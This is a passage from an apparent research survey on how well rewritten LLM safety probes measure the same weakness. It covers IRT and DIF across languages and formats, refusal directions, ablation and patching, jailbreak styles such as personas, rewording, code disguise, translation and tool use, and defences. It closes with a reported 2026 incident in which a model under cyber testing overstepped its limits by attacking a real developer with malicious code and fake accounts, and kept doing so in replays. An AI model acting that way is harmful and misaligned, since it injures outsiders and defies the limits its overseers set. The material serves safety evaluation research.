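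Judges and disguised intentions complicate the results for attack prompts. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard avoided both in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by using questions with definite answers. They tested 102 open models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on general knowledge questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

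Of the 250 mathematics problems, they used the quarter with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors and tested the other 187. The share of tested problems with significant DIF relative to English ranged from 34% to 63% across languages and averaged 48%. Excluding the most stable quarter raises this average, which would be about 36% over all 250 problems if the anchors have no DIF. That is still a large share for arithmetic, where neither cultural context nor a judge's opinion should matter much. On the knowledge questions, the share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

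Discrimination was far less stable across languages than difficulty. Dhar and colleagues measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language puts the items in the same order. For the mathematics problems, W was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Estimation error explains only part of the low agreement on discrimination. When they split the models into two groups and estimated discrimination separately for each group in the same language, the estimates had an average correlation of about 0.61, compared with 0.10 between languages.

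Safety probes may behave differently, since a model that reads Telugu badly will get sums wrong but may still refuse a harmful request. If the result does carry over, though, a translated probe could be as hard as the original but much worse at separating safe models from unsafe ones. Neither Dhar and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. Dhar and colleagues ran their DIF test only on difficulty because they couldn't find a set of anchors with stable discrimination.

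### DIF between model families

DIF can also appear between families of models that take the same version of a test. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favour particular families, such as Llama or Qwen, among models of similar ability. They used five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with responses from at least 1,800 models to each. Many of those models are adaptations of one another, so they split the models into two halves, keeping all models published by the same account together. They estimated the family effects in one half and scored the models in the other.

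The effects replicated, with a median correlation between the two halves of 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Zheng and Yang then kept only the half of each benchmark with the least DIF between families and ranked the models again. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. With random halves of the same benchmarks, 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, removing the items with the most DIF had no more effect than removing items at random.

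No family gained on every benchmark. Two language models compared the affected questions with similar unaffected ones and found no difference in content that explained the effect. A reviewer reading two versions of a probe would probably also miss this kind of differential item functioning (DIF).

The evidence on safety prompts is smaller in scale and suggests a simpler explanation, that developers differ in how strictly their models treat whole types of prompt. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, which includes direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. After matching the models by overall refusal, it found a handful of prompts that still favoured one developer, but these differences largely disappeared when it matched the models within each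 type of prompt. If one developer's models are stricter about copyright, for example, the copyright prompts will look biased when models are matched by overall refusal, just as a few geometry questions could look biased in a test of algebra. With so few models, though, the smaller comparisons within each type could also have missed real differences, which the paper doesn't rule out.

The same mistake is possible with rewritten probes. An analyst who matches models by a total score that mixes chat and tool-using tasks may find differential item functioning (DIF) that only reflects the mixture.

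### Do tests of refusal agree?

Stewart and colleagues' main result is that HarmBench measures more than one thing. They fitted several formulas to the responses of 81 models and used log-loss, where lower is better, to compare how well each formula predicted responses left out of the fitting. The log-loss was 0.470 with a single safety level and 0.258 with separate levels for direct, embedded and copyright requests.

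Keeping one safety level and adding a minimum chance of a safe response on each prompt lowers the log-loss to 0.322, which closes about 70% of the gap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that such a minimum helped only on HarmBench, and they suspect that the judge was lenient on some prompts. The three separate levels still predict better with fewer parameters, so the results still support more than one dimension, but less strongly than the full gap suggests.

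This seems to conflict with MultiJail, where Zhang and colleagues found one dominant factor. They treated data as one-dimensional only if the first factor was more than three times as strong as the second. The ratio was 7.4 for MultiJail and 3.3 for XSafety, which they call borderline. MultiJail probably has one dominant factor because its prompts are mostly short, direct questions about harmful topics, scored by one judge. XSafety also contains prompts that try to hijack a model's goal, and HarmBench includes embedded and copyright requests. A single factor across 18 topics suggests that changing a prompt's topic does little to change what it measures, while changing the form of the request is more likely to do so.

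Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three safety tests for agents: AgentHarm, InjecAgent (resistance to injected instructions) and R-Judge (spotting unsafe behaviour in records of other agents). The same 18 models ranked differently on each, which is reasonable because the tests target different weaknesses. The closest match was between AgentHarm and a chat test of harmful requests under three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for general knowledge, their rank correlation across 19 models was 0.72, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Willingness to help with harm therefore seems to carry over to some extent from chat to tool use, which is more encouraging than the weak match in Rodríguez and colleagues' eight models.

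AgentHarm's score in that study depends on how much of the harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails also scores as safer. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of the 18 models, although it had refused least often of Rodríguez and colleagues' eight models when told to act.

Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a small sample of models can be misleading. With their first seven models, AgentHarm and one of R-Judge's scores had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Rank correlations from eight or ten models, including those for tools and images in earlier sections, call for the same caution.

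### Does a factor reflect how the responses were scored?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did the broadest factor analysis and found three factors across eight benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 between their estimated safety levels. AdvBench formed a separate factor with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions, although we would expect it to group with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench because it also consists of direct harmful requests. The table also shows how each group was scored.

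| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Trained similarity model or classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The factors correspond to the scoring methods. The two string-matched benchmarks are the only ones on their factor, and all four benchmarks judged by a language model share another. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, but it is grouped with a test of factual accuracy, and both are scored by a small trained model.

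Part of this could be coincidence. If scoring had no effect and the groups formed at random, any two given benchmarks would form one of the two pairs about one time in 14. Putting a similarity model and a classifier in the same class is also a matter of judgement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue for treating the third factor as real, because models that do well on HarmBench tend to refuse harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, while AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't show the same trade-off.

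But string matching looks for particular phrases, so a model that declines in different words can fail both string-matched benchmarks while passing HarmBench. That would produce a factor that reflects how models word their refusals. Some scorers are also noisier than others. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models twice, a median of 2.8% of verdicts changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA.

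The direct test would be to rescore the existing AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench, the separate factor would be method bias. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report no such test. The number of factors is also unsettled, since two is the best number by one of their criteria and they describe only "at least two" as robust. Until someone rescores the responses, the split between AdvBench and HarmBench is weak evidence that two sets of direct harmful requests measure different weaknesses.

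### Short tests make a bad rewrite more costly

Item response models also let testers choose the most useful prompts. The information that a prompt gives about a model's safety level is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

P is the model's chance of responding safely. A prompt with a discrimination of 2 gives 1 unit of information when P is 50%, but only 0.19 when P is 95%. A prompt with a discrimination of 1 gives only 0.25 when P is 50%. In *adaptive* testing, a program estimates the model's safety level after each response and picks the unused prompt that gives the most information at that level.

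In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to shorten six benchmarks and measured how well the short tests reproduced the full ranking of models. Where a rank correlation above 0.90 was attainable, they needed at most a fifth of the prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, fewer than ten of the 5,694 prompts were enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 from about ten prompts on three benchmarks. The advantage over random selection fades in longer tests. With 50 prompts, random selection estimated the scores at least as well on five of their eight benchmarks.

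Rewriting errors matter more in short tests. One bad translation hardly matters in a test of 500 prompts, but it is a tenth of the evidence in a test of ten. The program also relies on stored values of a and b, which describe the original wording. A tester who replaces a leaked prompt with a paraphrase and keeps the old values is assuming that the two versions are equivalent, which still needs to be checked.

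Selecting prompts for high discrimination makes translation riskier, because discrimination was the least stable property in Dhar and colleagues' data. The researchers chose the most informative half of the knowledge questions in one language and used it to rank new models in another. The median rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 when they selected by difficulty alone and 0.78 when they also used discrimination. For mathematics, using discrimination as well made almost no difference.

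### Paraphrases, tools and images

All the DIF analyses above compare languages or groups of models. No one appears to have published a DIF analysis for paraphrased, tool-based or image versions of attack prompts.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) comes closest to an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF). It uses a regression to compare text-only attacks with attacks that combine text and images. On GPT-4o, the reference model, the odds of success were about 11 times higher for text-only prompts. The regression allows for some prompts being more effective than others and for the effect of images differing between models. But it has no term for DIF, which here would mean that a particular prompt becomes unusually strong or weak when combined with an image.

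The matched experiments in earlier sections tested too few models to fill the gap. With eight models and one run of each version, a prompt's result would be significant only if at least six models switched, all in the same direction, even before correction for testing hundreds of prompts. Repeated runs would improve the estimate for each of the eight models, but they wouldn't show whether the shift holds for other models.

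Testing paraphrases across many models would require relatively little new data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have responses from up to 192 models to the 296 HarmBench prompts they kept. Collecting one response from each of those models to a paraphrase of each prompt would take about 57,000 responses, roughly 3% of the number Zhang and colleagues collected for MultiJail. Tool and image versions would be harder to test, because fewer models accept them and the analyst would also have to measure whether each model can use the tools or read the images.

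## What happens inside the model, and whether one fix covers both versions

The methods described so far compare responses, but two versions of a probe can draw unsafe responses at the same rate for different reasons. Suppose two pupils each get a third of their arithmetic word problems wrong, one because he can't divide and the other because she misreads the questions. They have the same score but need different lessons. Psychologists therefore treat the process behind an answer as part of the evidence about what a test measures, which is one reason they ask people to think aloud when piloting an adapted test.

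A model might respond unsafely to 30% of the requests in each version of a probe set, but for different reasons. It may detect the harm in the original requests and answer anyway, but fail to detect it in the rewrites. Training the model to respond safely when it detects harm would then fix its responses to the originals but not to the rewrites. Researchers look for such differences by measuring what happens inside the model, or by correcting its responses to one version and retesting it with the other.

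### Directions, ablation and patching

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token. We can treat these numbers, called *activations*, as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers find a *direction* for harmfulness by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. A new request's distance along that direction, called its *projection*, roughly measures how strongly the model represents the request as harmful.

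A signal that researchers can read may have no effect on the response. *Ablation* tests this by removing the signal:

x′ = x − (x · r)r

Here x is the list of activations, r is the direction (scaled to length 1), and x · r is the projection. In two dimensions, for example, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the projection is 3 and x′ is (0, 4). If the model stops refusing after ablation, the direction probably contributed to its refusals. Researchers can also ablate single neurons, usually by fixing each one at its average value for harmless requests.

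*Patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. When they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, it resisted 86% of the time. Patching a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so no single layer accounted for the whole effect.

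### Do different attacks work in the same way?

An early study suggested that one fix might work against several types of jailbreak. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types on four open models. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change in the model's activations when the jailbreak was added to a harmful request. They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types. On average, 0% to 14% of these jailbreaks still succeeded, depending on the vector and model, compared with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same length was subtracted.

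Ball and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence of a shared mechanism. However, they built the vectors from attacks that worked, so every vector probably includes the change from refusing to answering. Subtracting any of them would then push the model back towards refusal, even if the attacks worked through different mechanisms.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for different routes by measuring a harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's request and a refusal signal at a later token, just before the response begins. Plain harmful requests activated both signals and harmless requests activated neither. Successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell into three patterns, and attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar ones.

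| Kind of rewriting | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona without rules | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request to sound acceptable | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A tester who replaces a persona prompt with a reworded request may therefore be testing whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it refuses. The tester may not be able to see this change in the attack success rate. On Llama, rewording succeeded 47% of the time and code 35%, which could easily look like a small difference in difficulty.

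In the second row of the table, the model answered even though its refusal signal was active, so that signal can't fully explain the decision to refuse. The harmfulness signal came back once the model began writing its response, strongly for the persona and reworded prompts and more weakly for code. A low reading before the response therefore doesn't mean the model has no information about the harm.

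### Tool use: harm recognised but not refused

Rodríguez and colleagues found that visible tools made all eight models they tested refuse less often. To find out why, they computed one harmfulness direction from chat requests and another from tool-using requests. They then tested each direction on the other kind of request and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request has a higher projection onto the direction than a random harmless one. The chat direction scored 0.76 to 0.91 on tool-using requests, and the tool direction scored 0.73 to 0.94 on chat requests. The models therefore still encoded much the same information about harm when they had tools.

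The link between that information and refusal did change. In all eight models, a request needed a stronger harmfulness signal to have an even chance of refusal with tools than in chat. Refusal rates fell most for requests with weak signals, and were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools among the third of requests with the weakest signals in each model. The threshold also moved by different amounts in different models, and the models where it moved least tended to refuse most with tools. This could help explain why chat refusals predicted the models' ranking so badly, since a chat test doesn't measure how far the threshold will move.

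The higher threshold partly restates the drop in refusals, because if refusal depends on the harmfulness signal, a model that refuses fewer requests must have a higher threshold. Comparing thresholds also assumes that the same projection means the same thing with and without tools, which is another form of the anchor problem. Adding tools moved activations along the harmfulness direction, though no more than along random directions, so the exact size of the threshold difference is uncertain. The signal's survival is more informative, because it makes a failure to recognise harm an unlikely explanation for most of the drop in refusals.

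Rodríguez and colleagues also measured how much individual neurons in four late layers contributed to the harmfulness signal. In seven models, these contributions had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 between two halves of the requests within the same setting (chat or tool use), but only 0.11 to 0.45 between chat and tool use. In those models, ablating the neurons most specific to chat weakened the signal in chat more than ablating the tool-specific neurons did, and the reverse was true for tool use. The eighth model, gpt-oss 20B, sends each token through only some of its components, which makes this kind of experiment harder to interpret.

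This ablation measured the harmfulness signal, not refusals, so it doesn't establish that chat and tool use have separate refusal mechanisms. The same experiment on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did not consistently show a separation. A tool list also changes the input in many ways unrelated to harm, so to interpret a correlation of 0.3, we would want to know how much an irrelevant addition of the same length changes the neurons' contributions.

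Gupta and colleagues tested the refusal signal more directly. With tools present, the signal fell in four of their five models, and a lower signal predicted an unsafe tool call in all five (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). They then reran harmful tool-using prompts with the signal restored to its value for the matching chat prompt, a method called patching. If the weaker signal were the whole problem, patching should have prevented most of the unsafe calls. The table gives the percentage of unsafe calls that it prevented, and how. Some rows don't add up because of rounding.

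| Model | Prevented | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Command R 7B | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 3 | 9 |

In four of the models, most unsafe calls remained after patching. Gemma is the exception, but only 13% of its 300 prompts had led to an unsafe call, so its 90% figure is based on about 39 cases. Patching worked mainly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. Of the calls that the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than whether its action is safe. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or tokens that they didn't patch.

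One team's finding that the harmfulness signal survived is compatible with the other's finding that the refusal signal weakened, because a signal that drops by the same amount for every request still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Both findings also support the main point, that a tool-using version of a chat probe tests more than whether the model recognizes the harmful request.

### Translation: harm recognised less clearly

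Translation seems to work differently. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. They found a refusal direction using the English requests, then ablated it while models answered requests in the other languages. The models complied with substantially more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and compliance was near or above 90% in all the languages where the models normally refused reliably.

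Translated attacks can succeed even when the refusal direction is the same in both languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of harmful requests in English and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor separation between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests. If a model represents harmful and harmless requests almost identically in Yoruba, the harmful requests won't trigger the refusal that they trigger in English.

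The original set of languages included only one with very few resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The refusal directions from English and Belarusian transferred well between those two languages, but the ones from Bashkir and Tajik did not transfer well to English. Ablating them left compliance with English requests at 6% and 33%, respectively.

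Raw compliance rates can be misleading here. Ablating the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik at 92%, which looks like a successful attack until we notice that it was 92% before. Ivanova therefore measures the share of the possible increase that ablation achieved:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Δ is zero for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests and −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests. The Bashkir value is negative because ablation lowered compliance from 88% to 72%.

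Ivanova considers these two directions too weak or noisy to be effective. The model rarely refuses in Bashkir and Tajik, which leaves few refusals from which to estimate a direction, so the failure of these directions doesn't show that the two languages have their own refusal mechanisms. Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages when the signal is strong enough, though less reliably than in Belarusian, where compliance fell to 1%. Harmful and harmless requests were also much harder to separate in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict.

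If both accounts are right, a probe translated into a rare language and a probe turned into a tool-using task can have the same attack success rate for different reasons. The translated probe tests whether the model recognises the harm, while the tool-using task tests whether it acts on that recognition. The comparison is indirect, because the teams used different requests and measurements, and mostly different models.

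### Images: a weaker use of the text mechanism

Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause refusals in their ten vision-language models. With typed requests, they found 48 to 130 in each model, less than 0.01% of the total. With harmful pictures, they found zero to nine using the same procedure, even though they searched more kinds of component.

They then ablated each group of neurons. When the typed request was harmful, ablating the text neurons reduced refusals by 43 percentage points on average, and ablating the picture neurons changed them by about 1 point. When the typed line was neutral and only the picture was harmful, ablating the text neurons still reduced refusals by 20 points. Ablating the picture neurons had no consistent effect, and in one model it raised refusals by 24 points. Refusals of harmful pictures therefore seem to depend partly on the mechanism for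 refusing harmful text, which is some evidence that the two versions share a weakness.

The small number of picture neurons is harder to interpret because the procedure tests neurons one at a time and can miss a mechanism spread over many of them. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures used in the search, yet no neuron passed the test, so something other than a few single neurons must have produced those refusals. In some models, ablating the text neurons mainly removed standard phrases such as "I cannot", and the models still declined in other words.

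In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) provide further evidence of a shared mechanism. They took refusal directions from text alone and strengthened them while three models described images. In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But the models also refused many safe images, up to 96% at one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

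The cause seems to be that any image moves a model's activations towards refusal. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activations for plain images in random colours, safe and unsafe images separated much better. This shift towards refusal may be why blank images made some models refuse more in the experiments described earlier. Both sets of experiments included Qwen3-VL-8B, so the explanation is plausible for that model, but no one has tested it directly.

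### How much depends on the measurement

Researchers looking for a refusal direction have to choose the requests, the token and the layer. No single choice is correct, and the choice can determine the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide at layer 12 but separate at layer 27. Examining only layer 12 would have missed the difference between recognising harm and refusing.

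In Gupta and colleagues' checks, ablating a refusal direction should have reduced refusals, but it raised them from 78% to 94% in Qwen3 14B. In Gemma 3 27B, ablating a corrected version of the direction raised them from 66% to 100%. Ablation should also leave responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged, but at the layers they used, only Command R's direction met the standard threshold for this. Their patching results for the other four models are therefore weaker evidence about refusal than the name "refusal direction" suggests.

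Directions can be more stable than this. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) estimated directions in one vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, each from a single category of harm such as violence or privacy. A defence built on any of these directions worked on the other categories almost as well as one built on the main direction, with average ASRs within 1.8 percentage points. But stability within one model and one kind of attack doesn't guarantee that a direction has the same meaning in chat and tool use.

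Most of these experiments also require access to a model's weights, so they cover open models, which are usually much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, as did Gupta and colleagues. A model that reasons before acting has another chance to detect the harm, so the signal just before its first token may matter less.

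A model can process the original and rewritten prompts differently even when both test the same weakness. Similarly, a bilingual person uses partly different knowledge to read a sum in French and in English, but both versions can still test arithmetic. Internal evidence is most useful when it predicts behaviour, such as which fixes will work.

### Does a fix for the original stop the rewrite?

If training a model to resist the original probe also stops the rewrite from working, that suggests the two versions share a weakness. If the rewrite still works, either the two versions test different weaknesses or the model only learned to recognise the original's wording.

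A filter that blocks particular phrases is the clearest example of a narrow fix. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built simulated chat services with different defences. One refused any prompt that matched one of eight known attack patterns, and it stopped every jailbreak in the original test. Maiorano then had a language model paraphrase a larger set of attacks without their trigger words. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for attempts to extract hidden instructions. Limits on response length, choice of model and request rate blocked as many paraphrased attacks as originals.

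Neither result is surprising, since the paraphrases deliberately avoided the filter's phrases and a rate limit doesn't depend on wording. The services mostly returned canned responses, so the experiment tested the defences rather than a model's weaknesses. But it does show that a defence can work for an irrelevant reason. The rate limit also stopped every attempt to extract confidential data, because it cut off the series of requests before the step that would have leaked the data. A tester who saw only the results might have concluded that the service now protected that data.

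### Safety training tested on other attacks

Chua and colleagues compared several safety-training methods against the same attacks. Ordinary refusal training used harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless conversations. Circuit Breakers and RepBend change the activations that harmful content produces. HARC, their own method, trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to appear together. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns of figures are ASRs, and the last is the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking XSTest requests that the model refused.

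| Training | Reworded request | Persuasive argument | Disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.0 | 65.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Circuit Breakers | 11.7 | 3.5 | 27.7 | 11.3 |
| RepBend | 1.3 | 0.3 | 29.5 | 87.8 |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |

Every method nearly stopped the reworded and persuasive versions, but none reduced the code version's success rate by more than about 7 points. After refusal training, the code version succeeded more often than before. The same happened on Qwen 2.5 7B, where its success rate rose from 42% to 51%, although each figure comes from a single training run.

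This matches the internal measurements, in which the model represented code prompts as almost harmless, so HARC had little harmfulness signal to connect to refusal. Together, the internal measurements and training results are good evidence that disguising a request as code tests a different weakness from rewording it. The two weaknesses may still overlap, since adding a second kind of training to HARC reduced the code version's success rate to 6% on Llama, though it also increased refusals on another set of harmless requests.

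In other training experiments, too, protection carried over to some attacks but not others. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained models to reason about safety using only plain harmful requests. Several simple attacks, including one that puts the request in the past tense, then succeeded much less often. But the training was less effective against a benchmark with thousands of jailbreak tactics, and training on a larger set did about as badly. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that break off partway, which a model tends to continue instead of refusing. Training on some kinds of incomplete prompt made most of the other kinds more successful, so a narrow fix can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks.

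Irpan and colleagues paired plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions and trained models to treat both alike. One method trained the model to give the same response to both, and another trained it to produce similar activations. Both methods reduced jailbreaks, but the first worked better, and the two seemed to change the models in different ways internally. A successful fix therefore doesn't show which mechanism caused the weakness.

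The choice of test set determines what kind of transfer an experiment can detect. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions and tested on 100 different requests rewritten in the same format. Success on that test shows that the fix works on new topics. To find out whether it also works on a new kind of rewriting, a tester would have to keep the topics similar and change the format.

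### When a fix is too broad

A rewrite can also stop working because the model now refuses more requests of every kind. RepBend reduced the average ASR on Qwen 2.5 7B from 63% to 2%, but the model then refused every harmless request in two test sets. A model that refuses everything blocks all attacks, whether or not they exploit the same weakness, so the drop in ASR can't show that the attacks shared a weakness that RepBend fixed.

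Refusal training on Llama is a less extreme case. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 percentage points, while the success rate of reworded attacks fell by 42 points. The two changes aren't directly comparable, because reworded attacks may be closer to the borderline than XSTest requests are. Circuit Breakers and HARC are better evidence that the reworded and persuasive versions exploit the same weakness, since they stopped most of both while refusals of harmless requests changed little or fell.

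As with images and speech, the harmless requests should have the same form as the rewrite, because a model that has learned to refuse anything disguised as code could still answer XSTest's plain questions. It also helps to test an attack that should be unrelated. If a fix stops that attack as well as it stops the original and the rewrite, its success on the rewrite is weak evidence that the rewrite has any special connection with the original.

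### Training on near-copies of a test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training models on close copies of one of Anthropic's own tests. The test put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs. Training the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

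The problem was almost solved by that measure, but scores on a separate automated audit of other misbehaviour did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A retest with a lightly edited scenario would probably have missed this, because the edited scenario would also have resembled the training data.

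The team then trained the model on chats much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. With about 3 million tokens of these chats, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it did better on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test situation is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak, but may only hide a broader one.

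The effect of training on the advice chats transferred to a test with tools and a very different task. Transfer to such a different version is good evidence that a fix is broad, but weaker evidence that both versions measure the same weakness. The training may have changed something more general, such as how the model represents its own character.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the gap between chat and tool use. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The team added tool definitions to these training tasks, though the requests had no use for them, and made the system prompts more varied. Misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell substantially, even though the users' requests in training had not changed. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the model rarely saw tools in safety training, and a developer can fix that without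 training on any harmful tool-using task.

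## Incidents rebuilt as tests, and tests that models recognise

The rewrites described so far all started from a written test. Testers can also rebuild a real situation in which a model misbehaved and check whether it does so again. The rebuilt version may leave out whatever caused the behaviour, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Matched experiments rarely capture either problem.

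### A replay of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could hack. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be approved. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

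Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in only 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions for some challenges also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off-limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route. A tester who corrected this mistake while rebuilding the challenge might see much less misbehaviour, because the model could then succeed by permitted means.

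Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, avoided that risk by starting from the incident's own records. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The team made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then let models continue from it for up to 50 turns. They kept the task and most of the summary, and left the safeguards off.

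In every run, a language model with no internet access now generated the result of each action, using details from the original records where it could. The team also replaced words such as "persona", which had described real people as simulated, with neutral ones. They then added clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, and tested Mythos 5 at nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, with 25 runs at each level.

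The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs. But when the researchers stopped at the same point and asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So Mythos 5 could state the relevant facts but didn't act on them. A tester who rewrote the incident as a question would have measured something different from its behaviour.

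Finally, the team added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, but the fall from 25 to 3 also shows that text in the summary could change the model's behaviour, so the clarifications didn't fail because Mythos 5 ignored the summary. They may have failed partly because the summary still listed the attack among its next steps, so the model was following what looked like its own plan. In ordinary use, such limits would usually come from the user or the system prompt, where a model might give them more weight.

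### Continuing an attack and starting one

The replay's 25 out of 25 can't be compared with the original 9 out of 43, because the replay begins when the attack is already under way. It measures whether a model continues an attack, while the original runs also measured whether it would start one.

The replay also differs from the original for other models, because they inherit notes that Mythos 5 wrote. Ten models continued the attack or prepared for a further one in 42% of 2,250 runs, but some of them might never have made the plan themselves. The replay could also understate other models' failures, because a scenario built from one model's incident probably suits that model best. Anthropic says of its own audits that differences between models may partly reflect a failure to find the set-up most likely to bring out each model's failures.

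Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often models start such attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's first use of this evaluation, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Each challenge opens with a summary of failed attempts, so the model starts out stuck, which was one likely cause of the original behaviour. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not going through with an attack.

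| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
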